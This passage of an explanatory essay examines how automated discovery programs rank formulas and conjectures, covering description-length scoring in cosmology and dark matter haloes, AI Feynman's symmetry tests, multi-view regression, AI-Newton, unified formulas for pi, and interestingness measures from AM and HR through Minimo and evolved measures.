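The winner's low score depends a lot on how the method measures simplicity. The formula θ₀ × exp(−exp(φ)) has only five nodes, but it uses more distinct symbols, so its structure takes 6.93 nats compared with the winner's 6.59. Its constant, θ₀, also has to be stated. The winner needs no constant partly because Sousa and colleagues chose small units to make the calculations more stable. In other units, the same curve would need a constant in front.

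Physicists mainly object that no known theory leads to four nested exponentials. Starobinsky's potential follows from adding one term to the equations behind general relativity, and a separate theory based on the Higgs field leads to the same formula. This is some evidence for the potential, but weaker than the evidence for the Friedmann equation, because nobody has tested these theories at the energies involved. Sousa and colleagues call the choice of model partly "a matter of personal preference", which seems fair while there are only three numbers to explain.

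When they replaced the structure cost with a prior based on published potentials, the top-ranked formula for one operator set became θ₀(θ₁ + (ln φ)²). This looks much more like a physicist's formula, and closely resembles some early proposals that were not among the prior's examples. Despite its familiar form, there is a reason to reject it that doesn't depend on taste. With the best-fitting constants, its energy has no lower limit, which would make the universe unstable unless further terms corrected it.

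### Dark matter haloes

Astronomers have less theory to rely on when they describe dark matter haloes, the clouds of dark matter that surround galaxies and galaxy clusters. They usually describe a halo's density at distance r from its centre with the Navarro–Frenk–White (NFW) profile, ρ₀/[(r/r_s)(1 + r/r_s)²], where ρ₀ sets the density and r_s the size. Navarro, Frenk and White found it in the 1990s by fitting curves to computer simulations, and attempts to derive it from theory remain incomplete.

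Martín, Yasin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolically regressing dark matter halo profiles using weak lensing*, searched formulas of up to ten nodes using 149 galaxy clusters. They inferred each cluster's mass from the way its gravity distorts the images of galaxies behind it. The winning density formula was

1/(θ₀ × (θ₁r)^(r²)).

The NFW profile ranked 221st. Its published total is 64 nats worse than the winner's, although its listed components imply a gap of about 75. The two formulas have the same number of constants, but the winner fits much better. With a prior built from physics equations, the winner stayed first and NFW fell to 338th.

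NFW's rank also depends heavily on how it is written. When Martín and colleagues replaced its size constant with the reciprocal, the profile fell to 2,436th. The program sets a constant to zero if it is indistinguishable from zero given the data. Before the replacement, this happened for 11 clusters and turned their NFW profiles into a different formula.

Noise probably doesn't explain all of the gap. In earlier tests on artificial NFW clusters, the search recovered the profile when errors were about 5%, and NFW usually stayed in roughly the top ten at realistic noise levels, but here it ranked 221st. The profile may describe these clusters poorly, or one of the study's assumptions, such as perfectly spherical haloes, may be wrong. The machine's ranking gives scientists more reason to doubt their usual formula here than in the other three astrophysical cases.

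The winner still isn't a good replacement. Its exponent is a distance squared, so the family of curves it can produce changes if astronomers measure in light years instead of megaparsecs, and a law of nature can't depend on that choice. Martín and colleagues discuss the same problem in the formula that came 21st, 1/r + r/(θ₀θ₁^r), whose two terms have different units. Its good score depended on a constant hidden in the choice of units. Writing that constant explicitly would make the units consistent, but each cluster would need its own value, and the description length would rise from 859 to 1,741 nats.

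Several of the best formulas also behave strangely near the centre. The sixth-ranked formula, r²/(θ₀θ₁^r), gives a density of zero there, which Martín and colleagues call unphysical. The measurements began well outside the centre and were noisiest at the smallest distances, so they provide little evidence against such a formula. Simulations and other observations do provide evidence about the centre, although their results differ on how steeply the density rises.

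The score agreed with astronomers' expectations on one question, favoring a single formula for all clusters over a separate one for each. When Martín and colleagues let each cluster have its own formula, the result was 51 different formulas and a total description length of 1,752 nats, compared with 841 for the shared formula. Most of the difference came from having to state which formula belonged to which cluster.

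### Agreement about how people travel

Programs sometimes find the kind of formula that researchers already use, even from real, noisy data. Geographers have long used "gravity" models of travel, in which the number of trips between two places increases with their populations and decreases with the distance between them, much as gravitational force depends on mass and distance. In 2025, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and three colleagues reported that the formulas a program learned from data on human mobility resembled gravity models and described the data well.

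This agreement is about the formula's general form, not necessarily its details. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo cite the mobility work as one of several cases in which many different formulas explain the same real data about equally well.

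## Do discovery programs look for symmetry and unification?

A program that fits one data set at a time scores a formula by its length, constants and errors on that data set, so a law gets no credit for covering others. Russeil, Olivetti de França and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploring Multi-view Symbolic Regression methods in physical sciences* that a formula found this way is tuned to its own data set and may not be a general law. Several groups have tried to build programs that reward breadth, but they define breadth quite differently.

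### When one law is cheaper than two

A small invented example shows how the credit can work. A physicist seals some gas in a container and makes two tables of 25 measurements each. For one table, they change the volume V at a constant temperature, and the pressure follows a/V. For the other, they change the temperature T at a constant volume, and the pressure follows bT. The law cT/V covers both tables. If the pressures are around 100 kilopascals and the errors around 1, Desmond's description length gives these costs, in nats:

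| Law | Structure | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/V, for the volume table | 3.30 | 5.67 | 8.96 |
| bT, for the temperature table | 3.30 | 5.67 | 8.96 |
| Both separate laws | 6.59 | 11.33 | 17.92 |
| cT/V, for both tables | 8.05 | 6.01 | 14.06 |

The shared law takes longer to state than either separate law but less than the two together. Its structure alone has a longer description than the two separate structures combined, but it saves more than that difference by needing only one constant instead of two. That constant takes slightly longer to state than either separate one, because 50 measurements fix it more precisely than 25. If the shared law is true, it will also fit about half a nat worse on average, since one constant has to serve both tables. It still comes out about 3.4 nats ahead, which means odds of about 29 to 1 in its favour.

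The program would reject cT/V on either table alone. In the volume table, T never changes, so cT/V fits exactly as well as a/V, but its penalty is 4.75 nats larger, which makes the odds about 116 to 1 against it.

The same accounting changes one of the cosmology results, in which the Friedmann equation lost to one formula on the galaxy ages and to another on the supernovae. If the program had scored both data sets together and counted the equation's structure only once, the equation's total would have been 734.2 nats, practically tied with the two winners' combined 734.6. Using the same constants for both data sets could lower the equation's total by nearly 4 nats more if the constants agreed. Other formulas' totals would fall by similar amounts, though, so only a new search could show which formula would rank first.

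### How AI Feynman uses symmetry

AI Feynman works on one data set at a time, but it looks for structure that most programs ignore. Udrescu and Tegmark built it around properties that equations in physics often have, which makes its preference for them an inherited bias. Their main example is the gravitational force between two bodies, with the position of each given by three coordinates:

F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²]

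This has nine variables and 20 nodes, even if squaring counts as one operation. AI Feynman receives only a table of numbers and the units of each column. It solves the problem by repeatedly turning it into a smaller one:

| After this step | What the program still has to find | Variables |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensional analysis | a / [(b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²] | 6 |
| Symmetry tests | a / [(b − 1)² + g² + h²] | 4 |
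| Separability test | a, and 1 / [(b − 1)² + g² + h²] | 1 and 3 |
| Polynomial fits | nothing | 0 |

**Dimensional analysis** uses the fact that both sides of an equation must have the same units. The program divides the force by Gm₁²/x₁², which is also a force, and replaces the nine variables with six unitless ratios, such as a = m₂/m₁ and b = x₂/x₁.

The next tests require the force at points that are not in the table. The program therefore trains a neural network to predict the result from the six ratios, and uses its predictions for the missing points.

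The program tests for symmetry by adding the same amount to two variables and checking whether the network's output changes. If the change is less than seven times the network's usual error, the program treats the output as depending only on the difference between the two variables. It replaces c and d with g = c − d, and e and f with h = e − f. Physically, moving both bodies the same distance in the same direction leaves the force between them unchanged. The program also tests whether it can replace a pair of variables with their sum, product or ratio.

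A function is **separable** if it splits into parts with no variables in common. If f(x, y) is the product of a function of x and a function of y, then f(x, y) × f(p, q) = f(x, q) × f(p, y) for any fixed p and q. The network's predictions pass this test when the program separates a from the other variables, so the program can solve for each part on its own.

The part that depends on a is a simple polynomial. The other part becomes a polynomial when AI Feynman takes its reciprocal, one of several transformations it tries. When polynomials don't work, the program uses brute force, testing every valid string of symbols in order of length and weighing each string's length against its error. Many of the other equations needed this step.

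Udrescu and Tegmark tested AI Feynman on 100 equations from Feynman's lectures, allowing two hours of processor time for each. It found all 100, while Eureqa, the earlier genetic programming system, found 71 (the paper's conclusion gives 68%). Udrescu and Tegmark had used these equations to tune AI Feynman, so a fairer test is the 20 harder equations they chose from other physics textbooks after fixing its settings. AI Feynman found 18 of those and Eureqa found 3.

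One of its two failures shows how much the symmetry tests matter. The formula for the power of gravitational waves splits into separate parts, but the neural network was not accurate enough for the program to detect this. A brute-force search for the whole formula would have taken about two years.

The advantage over Eureqa shrinks when the formulas don't come from physics. On another benchmark, mostly rather arbitrary combinations of functions, AI Feynman found 66.7% of the formulas and Eureqa 48.9%. The method also needs very good data. The gravitation example took a million data points, and the program tolerated random errors of only about 0.001%. *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) extended the symmetry tests to more general patterns and made the program far more robust to noise. Even so, *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) observes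 that automated symbolic regression still depends on experts to prepare the data, especially to choose the coordinates.

Finding a symmetry within one equation is also different from unifying several phenomena. Eight of the 100 Feynman equations contain the factor √(1 − v²/c²), where v is a speed and c is the speed of light. They include formulas for momentum, energy and the density of moving electric charge, and physicists derive all eight from special relativity. AI Feynman solved them as eight unrelated problems, and its scoring did not reward solutions for sharing a factor.

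### Merging theories from different worlds

*Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning* (Wu and Tegmark, 2018) describes a program that stores what it learns in one setting and looks for similarities with what it learned elsewhere. The program learns from the motion of a ball through simulated worlds in which different regions have different forces. It forms a separate theory for each region, consisting of a formula for the ball's next position and a rule for where the formula applies.

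In one region, the formula at first contained numbers such as 1.99999999 and −0.99999994. The program replaces such numbers with whole numbers or simple fractions when this shortens the total description. Here the replacement cut the formula from 212.7 bits to 55.6, and the errors took slightly fewer bits too. The result for the horizontal position was

next x = 2 × (current x) − (previous x) + 0.010882,

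with a matching formula for the vertical position. This describes constant acceleration, because the distance the ball moves changes by the same amount at every step.

To merge theories, the program groups formulas that have similar description lengths. Within each group, it keeps the formulas with the most common structure and replaces the numbers that differ with parameters. Here, 0.010882 became p₁, and the corresponding number for the vertical position became p₂. Wu and Tegmark call the result a "gravity" master theory.

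The paper's goal is to shorten the total description, but the program merges theories without checking that this shortens it. In this example, merging would shorten it slightly. By Wu and Tegmark's formulas, the numbers that the merged theories share (the 2s and −1s) take up only about 5 of the 55.6 bits. The two accelerations take up the rest, and the program would still have to record those for every region. Merging would therefore save about 5 bits for each additional region.

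Calling the merged theory "gravity" also overstates the result. The simulated worlds include uniform electric fields, which can make a charged ball accelerate in exactly the same way. The merged formula covers both cases, but physicists would want evidence of a common cause before concluding that gravity and electricity are the same force, and the program cannot represent one.

Stored theories sped up learning. In new worlds, the program reached a rough level of accuracy after 15 rounds of training, while a version with no past experience needed 80. But that version lacked all stored theories, merged or not, so the comparison doesn't show whether merging helped.

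### One form for several data sets

Wu and Tegmark's program looks for a common form after it has learned the separate theories. Multi-view symbolic regression requires one from the start. In *Multi-View Symbolic Regression* (Russeil, Olivetti de França and colleagues, 2024), the program fits each candidate formula to every data set separately, so the constants can differ, and then judges the formula by its worst fit. An epidemic, for example, might follow the same kind of curve in every country but spread faster in some than in others. In symbols, the program looks for the formula f that minimizes

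the largest, over all data sets i, of [the smallest error of f on data set i].

The smallest error is the one that f leaves when its constants take their best values for that data set.

Several incomplete data sets can together reveal a formula that none would reveal alone. Russeil and colleagues cut a cubic curve into four short pieces and gave each piece to the program as a separate data set. A simpler polynomial could often fit a single noisy piece, but when the program had to fit all four, it recovered a correct formula at almost every combination of noise and size limit.

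They also tried it on real measurements of light passing through chemical solutions. Beer's law says that absorbance (a logarithmic measure of how much light a solution blocks) is proportional to concentration. For strong solutions the measured absorbance levels off instead, because of the limits of the instrument. Using data on four different molecules, the program found

absorbance = ln[1/(μ + e^(−εx))],

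where x is the concentration and each molecule has its own μ and ε. If μ is zero, this reduces to Beer's law, εx. Otherwise it levels off at ln(1/μ).

A chemist can see a possible mechanism in this formula. The term e^(−εx) is the fraction of light that gets through the solution, and μ behaves like a little stray light that always reaches the detector. The program was given no information about stray light, and the formula isn't quite right for it. With no dissolved substance, the formula gives a slightly negative absorbance, about −0.05 when the plateau is at 3. Dividing by the total light, 1 + μ, would correct this, but would do little to improve a score based on fit.

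Requiring a formula to fit many data sets can separate formulas that look equally good on one. Russeil and colleagues used the daily share price changes of ten companies to search for a formula for how often changes of each size occur. On the S&P 500 share index, the new formula that did best on individual companies had an error of 0.075, compared with 0.079 for a standard formula, the Cauchy distribution. Across individual companies, the typical error was 0.246 for the new formula and 0.305 for the Cauchy distribution.

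However, a formula with enough adjustable constants can fit any number of data sets without unifying them, and the 2024 program had no penalty for extra constants. Russeil and colleagues found a related problem in 2025 when they compared four multi-view programs on five real problems. PySR found an accurate formula for the brightness of exploding stars. Only two of its constants differed between light curves, but it had seven more that were the same for all of them, and the researchers thought experts would probably reject it as too hard to interpret. They recommend penalizing constants, for instance with description length, as Martín and colleagues later did for dark matter haloes.

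### Consistency with accepted theory

A program can also judge a formula by whether it follows from a theory that scientists already accept. AI-Descartes (*AI Descartes*, 2021) first finds formulas that fit the data and then uses automated reasoning to test whether a set of axioms implies them. For example, a charge q moving at speed v around a circle of radius r has a magnetic moment of qvr/2. From noisy data, AI-Descartes found 0.5022qvr. The axioms don't imply that exact formula, but the program could prove that they imply one of the same form with some constant in place of 0.5022. Four of the five Feynman problems in this test needed this looser kind of proof.

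The program can also measure how far a formula is from anything the axioms imply, but it can't correct the formula. *Evolving Scientific Discovery by Unifying Data and Background Knowledge with AI Hilbert* (2023) attributes this to AI-Descartes using the theory only after it has generated formulas from the data. AI-Descartes's successor, AI-Hilbert, uses the axioms and data together to look for laws that can be written as polynomials. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that it also produces certificates that verify these laws.

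Kepler's third law shows what such a certificate can look like. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius R and period T, with acceleration A, two axioms are

AT² − 4π²R = 0 and AR² − GM = 0.

Multiplying the left one by R², the right one by T², and subtracting gives GMT² − 4π²R³ = 0, which is Kepler's law. The multipliers R² and T² are the certificate. They may take a long search to find, but checking them takes only a few lines of algebra.

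These programs reward what Kuhn called consistency, here meaning agreement with accepted theories, and this can indirectly reward unification. A formula that follows from general relativity is also supported by everything else the theory explains. Checking for consistency would favour the Friedmann equation over θ₀xˣ, provided someone could state the relevant theory in a form the program could use. It would also have counted against general relativity in 1915, when Newton's theory was the accepted one.

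### Building concepts across experiments

AI-Newton is designed to build the background theory itself. In *AI-Newton*, Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave the program 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes, including collisions, pendulums and orbits. It received the objects, their arrangement and noisy measurements of their positions over time, but no concept of mass, force or energy.

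In each trial, AI-Newton picks an experiment and a few concepts, then searches for a relation between those concepts. If some quantity stays constant, the program saves it as a new concept. For example, it defined mass by hanging a ball from a standard spring and recording how far the spring stretched. If a law also holds in several other experiments, the program saves it as a general law.

When a general law fails in a new experiment, AI-Newton tries to repair it by adding simple terms. It found that the total kinetic energy of colliding balls stays the same, but this is false for a ball on a spring. The program restored the law by adding a term for the energy stored in the spring, and extended it to gravity with further terms. With up to 1,200 trials per run, it found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average, including the conservation of energy and Newton's second law.

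In mechanics, a general law is often much shorter than the narrow ones, whereas in the gas example it was longer. Newton's second law needs one term for acceleration and one for each kind of force, but the full equation for a ball on a slope attached to a spring has dozens of symbols. AI-Newton can derive the long equation from the short law instead of searching for it. A program given data from only that one experiment would have to search for the whole equation, and its full length would count towards its complexity.

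AI-Newton's experiments were simulations that followed Newtonian mechanics exactly, so there were general laws to find. Its treatment of mass also shows a limit to how it unifies. In some runs it defined both gravitational mass, from how far a hanging ball stretches a spring, and inertial mass, from how fast a ball on a spring oscillates. It found that the two always had the same value and kept only one, which makes its theory shorter. Einstein thought the equality needed an explanation, and it became a starting point for general relativity.

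### Many formulas for pi

Mathematicians can prove that two formulas are related, so unification in mathematics doesn't have to rely on fit to data. The largest attempt to automate it, *From Euler to AI* (Raz, Shalyt and colleagues, 2025), used language models to search 455,050 papers for formulas that calculate π, and had 385 after checking the candidates numerically.

The program first rewrites each formula as the simplest recurrence that generates it, meaning a rule that calculates each term from earlier ones. Many formulas that look different turn out to have the same recurrence, which reduced the 385 to 153. The program then compares how quickly and how efficiently the recurrences approach their limits. When two of them match, it looks for an exact algebraic transformation from one to the other. For example, it found that these two series are related:

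π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …

π − 3 = 1/(1×2×3) − 1/(2×3×5) + 1/(3×4×7) − …

The transformation connects the two series at every step of the calculation, which is a stronger result than both series being related to π. Raz and colleagues proved relations of this kind for 360 of the 385 formulas (94%).

They also derived 166 of the formulas (43%) from a single object, which they call a conservative matrix field. It is a three-dimensional grid with a two-by-two table of numbers, or matrix, for every step from one point to a neighbouring one. A route through the grid corresponds to multiplying the matrices along it, and the result depends only on where the route starts and ends. From the point (1, 2, 1), for instance, moving one step in the x direction and then one in the y direction gives the same result as moving in the opposite order:

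```
x then y:   [1   2] [1   2]   [2   8]
            [1   4] [½   3] = [3  14]

y then x:   [1   1] [1   3]   [2   8]
            [½  2½] [1   5] = [3  14]
```

Continuing forever in one direction produces a sequence of fractions that approaches a number related to π. Different directions and starting points give different formulas, including ones by Euler, Gauss and Lord Brouncker. This resembles Kitcher's idea of explanation, in which a few strict patterns yield many conclusions.

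Raz and colleagues also used the field to generate 1,693 new formulas. Relative to the length of each step through the grid, the best one approached its limit twice as fast as any formula from the literature that they had placed in the field.

However, the unifying object came from researchers rather than the program. According to *Algorithm-assisted discovery of an intrinsic order among mathematical constants* (2023), they found fields like this one by generalizing continued fractions that an earlier program, the Ramanujan Machine, had generated. More than half of the formulas remain outside the field, though Raz and colleagues expect better algorithms to bring in more of them. Shvets (2026), in *Order-3 π-formulas, Apéry-like kernels, and Clausen functoriality for Conservative Matrix Fields*, has since shown that three of the more complicated recurrences in their appendix, two for π and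 one for another constant, are built from simpler ones.

### What a shorter total misses

A shorter total description reflects part of what people value in unification, which is needing fewer separate assumptions. But, as with MOND, a theory scores no better for having predicted a result correctly in advance. If a physicist had worked out cT/V before anyone heated the container, the total description would still be 3.4 nats shorter.

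The total also leaves out phenomena that nobody has measured yet. James Clerk Maxwell's equations unified electricity and magnetism in the 1860s and implied that electromagnetic waves of many lengths could exist. Heinrich Hertz first produced radio waves in the late 1880s. A rival set of equations that was just as short and fitted the data of the 1860s equally well would have had the same total description length, even if it had ruled out radio waves.

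A short law also doesn't explain why it holds. The kinetic theory explains cT/V by the motion of molecules, which move faster in a hotter gas and hit the walls more often in a smaller container. The theory adds assumptions about molecules, so on these two tables alone it would make the total longer. It shortens the total only if the total also includes the other regularities in Friedman's example.

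Including them is harder than adding more tables, because a common mechanism often produces formulas with very different forms. Gravity makes planets move in ellipses and makes the sea rise about twice a day, but a multi-view search would find no common form for an orbit and a tide table, however well it handled the constants. To attribute both to gravity, a program would have to derive each formula from the same law, as AI-Newton does for its balls and springs.

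## How do conjecture-making programs decide what is interesting?

A program that only had to be correct could go on producing true statements forever. If it knows 1,000 theorems, joining any two of them with "and" gives 499,500 more true statements, and joining those in pairs gives about 125 billion, none worth reading. In 1957, Allen Newell and colleagues called listing derivations one by one the "British Museum algorithm". Gangloff (2026) remarks in *What makes a theorem interesting?* that this method yields almost nothing anyone would call mathematics.

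Current generators have the same trouble on a smaller scale. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (Das, 2026) describes a project in which language models wrote 792 conjectures about soluble groups, a family of algebraic objects. About 420 were distinct, and 40 survived a computer search for counterexamples. Another system, LeanConjecturer, produced over 12,000 candidates in topology and set theory, of which about 3,700 were valid and too hard for a standard automatic prover. Filters like these remove duplicates, errors and obvious statements, but they don't rank the conjectures that remain.

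### Ratings written by hand

Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician (AM), a program from the 1970s, started with simple ideas about sets and lists and used 243 hand-written rules to create new concepts and rate them. A concept's rating depended on factors such as how many examples it had and whether it was linked to concepts that already had high ratings. AM explored the highest-rated concepts next. When it applied a rule for examining extreme cases to the divisors of a number, it picked out numbers with very few divisors, including the primes, which have exactly two.

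The ratings are a proxy for fruitfulness, meaning whether a concept will lead to others, and they can easily be wrong. A rule that marks down concepts with few examples would reject the perfect numbers, which equal the sum of their smaller divisors, because there are only four below 10,000. The program would then miss Euclid's theorem that 2^(p−1) × (2^p − 1) is perfect whenever 2^p − 1 is prime.

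Critics doubted how much AM had discovered for itself. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat's written account did not match the program, which made it hard to tell what the general rules had achieved. In the same year Lenat and John Seely Brown, in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*, traced much of the success to the way AM stored concepts, as short programs in the language Lisp. One such program tested whether two lists were equal by checking that their first items matched and then that the remainders matched. Without the first check, it tests only whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. Small changes to Lisp programs often produced good mathematics because Lisp was already close to mathematics. AM therefore inherited a bias from Lisp, though perhaps not one Lenat had planned.

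Simon Colton's HR, from around 2000, also used hand-written measures, but fewer and more general ones. One measure, applicability, is the share of a sample that fits a concept. For example, HR came up with the concept of a number whose count of divisors is itself a divisor, such as 12, which has six divisors, though two mathematicians had already defined it. Six of the first 20 whole numbers qualify (1, 2, 8, 9, 12 and 18), so the concept's applicability on that sample is 0.3. HR also conjectured that the odd numbers of this kind are all perfect squares. This is true because an odd number has only odd divisors, so its count of divisors, which is one of those divisors, must be odd, and only squares have an odd count.

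The table gives four of HR's measures, with a statement that each would misjudge if a program used it alone.

| Measure | What it rewards | Human virtue | A misjudged statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Examples that no other concept shares | Originality | Rejects "a number above 1 is prime exactly when it divides a product only by dividing one of the factors", since the new definition picks out the old primes |
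| Surprisingness | A link between concepts built in different ways | Surprise | Admits "every prime divisible by four is a perfect square", which is true only because there are no such primes |
| Applicability | A large share of known objects as examples | Generality | Rejects "no positive whole numbers satisfy a² = 2b²", which makes √2 irrational, since the concept has no examples |
| Comprehensibility | Few steps of construction | Simplicity | Admits "every number equals itself" |

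### Keeping only what earlier conjectures miss

Siemion Fajtlowicz's Graffiti, a program from the 1980s, mostly proposed inequalities about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. It kept a conjecture only if earlier ones did not imply it. A later version checked this by requiring a new upper bound to be lower than every earlier bound for at least one stored graph.

Suppose the program wants upper bounds on the independence number, the largest number of points with no two joined. Let n be the number of points, m the largest number of lines with no point in common, and d the smallest number of lines meeting at any point. Three true bounds give these values:

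| Graph | Independence number | n − 1 | n − m | n − d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star with 5 points | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ring of 5 points | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 points, all joined | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Chain of 4 points | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

If the program already has n − m, it discards n − 1, which is never lower. It keeps n − d, which is lower when every point is joined to every other.

This produced conjectures that mathematicians cared about. One of Graffiti's conjectures was that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never more than the graph's independence number, and Fan Chung published a proof in 1988. But this kind of novelty depends on the order of discovery. A program that had already found the law of cosines, c² = a² + b² − 2ab cos C, would reject Pythagoras's theorem, which is the special case where C is a right angle.

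Randy Davila's successor program, TxGraffiti, also counts the stored graphs for which a bound is exactly right. In the table, n − 1 is exact once, and n − m and n − d are exact twice each. The count is a proxy for sharpness, since a bound that is often exact can't be improved much. It would undervalue the rule that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, because in a real triangle their sum never equals the third side.

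### Few symbols and many digits

The Ramanujan Machine, whose continued fractions later led Raz and colleagues to their unified account of formulas for π, looks for short expressions that match a known constant. It lists simple expressions in the constant, and separately lists continued fractions built from small whole numbers. It compares the two lists to a limited number of digits, then recomputes the matches much more precisely. One result was

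e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …))).

Stopping after each successive number gives 3, 2.75, 2.722, 2.71875 and 2.71833, closing in on 2.71828.

The second comparison is necessary because a big search finds coincidences. A million expressions and a million fractions make a trillion pairs. If their values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about a hundred pairs would agree to ten digits by chance, but at 50 digits the expected number is practically zero.

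Shortness here stands in for elegance, and digits for truth. Digits are very good evidence, but they aren't proof. The number e^(π√163) differs from 262,537,412,640,768,744 by less than a trillionth, so the two agree to about 30 significant figures. A program that required 25 would admit the false statement that e^(π√163) is a whole number. (The near miss is no accident, as it happens, and number theorists can explain it.)

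### Hard to prove

Many recent systems use a single criterion based on proof. Gangloff credits Patel and colleagues (2026) with dividing the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement. A 20-symbol statement that needs a 2,000-symbol proof scores 100. The ratio is a proxy for depth, and Fermat's Last Theorem would score very high because its statement is short and its proof is long.

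A high ratio of proof length to statement length would also favour many tedious results. "1,000,003 is prime" is a short statement, and the plain way to prove it is to divide by all 168 primes below 1,000. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, describe a more extreme case. A Boolean formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and it is unsatisfiable if no choice of values makes it true, as with "(p or q) and not p and not q". For a typical large unsatisfiable formula, mathematicians believe that the shortest proof of unsatisfiability is exponentially long, because it amounts to trying every combination of values. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) also places such statements outside what people can understand or care about, yet the ratio would rank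 them near the top, well above Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which he proved in a few lines.

The obvious fix is to look for theorems that are hard but not too hard. Poesia, Broman and colleagues built this goal into a program called Minimo (*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, 2024), which starts with the axioms of a subject and an untrained language model. The model proposes conjectures, tries to prove them, and learns from the proofs it finds. It aims for conjectures that it can only just prove. When a search fails, Minimo also extracts statements that it proved along the way, which gives it hundreds more examples to learn from.

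Minimo measures a theorem's difficulty by the logarithm of the probability its model assigns to the proof. If the model gives the three steps of a proof probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole proof has a probability of 0.01, and the logarithm is −4.6. If training raises the probability of each step to 0.8, the logarithm becomes −0.67. The same theorem now counts as easy, and the program moves on to other conjectures.

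This rule resembles the human taste for a challenge within reach. But as Gangloff points out, how hard a result is to prove depends as much on the prover as on the result. For a beginner prover that counts up from zero, the rule might rate (7 + 5) + (3 + 8) = 23 as interesting. Mathematicians who followed it in 1900 would have dropped Fermat's Last Theorem as hopeless. Poesia and colleagues wanted conjectures that would train a prover, and the rule worked for that purpose, since the program got better at textbook theorems that it had not trained on. That improvement doesn't show whether anyone would want to read the conjectures.

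### Compression

Aksenov and colleagues argue that people value the part of mathematics that definitions and lemmas can shorten. They model this shortening with ordinary place notation. Writing 347 in single strokes takes 347 marks, but with symbols for ten and a hundred it takes 3 + 4 + 7 = 14.

They measured the same effect in Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written for the proof-checking language Lean. For each entry, they compared its length as written with its length after replacing defined terms by their definitions until no defined terms remained. The typical written length stayed between about 50 and 120 symbols, regardless of how many layers of definitions an entry relied on. The expanded length roughly doubled with each layer, and the longest expanded entry reached about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

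One proposal uses two measures of interest, both based on compression. Reductive compression is high when definitions make an entry much shorter, and deductive compression is high when a short statement has a very long proof. Both measures could be refined with a method like Google's original page ranking, so that a result also scores higher when it supports other valuable results.

Compression seems closer than proof length to what people mean by unification, but its deductive and reductive forms need to be used together. Like the proof-to-statement ratio, deductive compression alone would admit the random Boolean formulas. Reductive compression alone would exclude those but admit trivial statements such as "zero is infinitesimal". That Mathlib entry has eight symbols as written and about 3.6 × 10³¹ when expanded, because it mentions a sophisticated number system. Aksenov and colleagues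 recognise that such entries get their depth from the concepts they mention and contribute little compression themselves.

A program could instead judge a result by how much it shortens the proofs of other results. A lemma that takes 60 lines to state and prove, and shortens 20 later proofs by five lines each, makes the library 40 lines shorter. If only ten proofs use it, the library is ten lines longer. This measure corresponds well to usefulness, and it would rule out "zero is infinitesimal" unless many proofs needed it. But it would also rule out the theorem that four colours are enough for any flat map, which took over a century to prove, because few other proofs use it.

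### Asking a language model

Some systems ask a language model whether a statement is interesting and use its answer in place of a mathematician's overall judgement. The answer can draw on what the model's training text contains about which results people admire. But the model may rate a statement as interesting just because it resembles a famous one. For example, "Infinitely many pairs of neighbouring primes differ by at least two" sounds like the twin prime conjecture, but it is trivial because every pair after 2 and 3 differs by at least two.

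Das uses resemblance in a more controlled way. The method turns each conjecture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning, then measures how far the conjecture lies from a cluster of known ones, allowing for how widely the cluster spreads in each direction. This distance is meant to measure non-triviality, and Das suggests that it could also help flag incorrect statements.

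Such help would be useful, because one of the paper's showcase conjectures is false. HypothesiX, a program built on GPT-5, generated a quantity for bounding the number of twin primes (primes that differ by two). To calculate it, you choose a number Q that is a product of different primes, including 2 and 3, and count how many primes up to x leave each remainder on division by Q. For each pair of remainders r and r + 2 that both share no factor with Q, you take the smaller of the two counts, and then you add these up. The conjecture was that the number of twin prime pairs up to x is never more than this total plus two. Das checked it for Q = 30 and Q = 210, with x up to a million, but it fails for Q = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 and x = 13. The only prime up to 13 that doesn't divide Q is 13, so at least one count in every pair is zero and the total is zero. The conjecture therefore allows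 at most two twin prime pairs up to 13, but there are three, (3, 5), (5, 7) and (11, 13).

### Evolving a measure

People wrote all of these rules. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) had a program search for a rule instead. They first built FERMAT, an environment in which a program can develop a theory step by step by making new definitions from old ones, proposing conjectures, and sending those to an automatic prover. For example, a program can start with "the next number" and repeat that step to define addition, repeat addition to define multiplication, and multiply a number by itself to define squaring.

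At each step, a measure of interestingness, written as a short computer program, influences which definitions the conjecture-making program builds on. EvoAbstract evolves these measures much as genetic programming evolves formulas, except that a language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes the altered copies. Every eight rounds, the model saves useful pieces of the best measures for reuse.

The reward determines what counts as "interesting". A measure of interestingness earned one point whenever the theory it guided reached an item on a list of known mathematics. The list for number theory had 180 definitions, theorems and conjectures, mostly from an introductory textbook, and the list for the arithmetic of a finite system with 27 elements had 67. Only concepts that people had put on the list counted, although Gangloff describes the measure as learned independently of what people select and judged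 by how many concepts it produces.

The table shows the average number of listed items reached in 60-second runs from three starting points. FunSearch is the same evolutionary method without the stored pieces.

| Measure | Zero and "next number" | Basic arithmetic | Finite system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
| HR's applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
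| HR's comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| Equal mix of HR's measures | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
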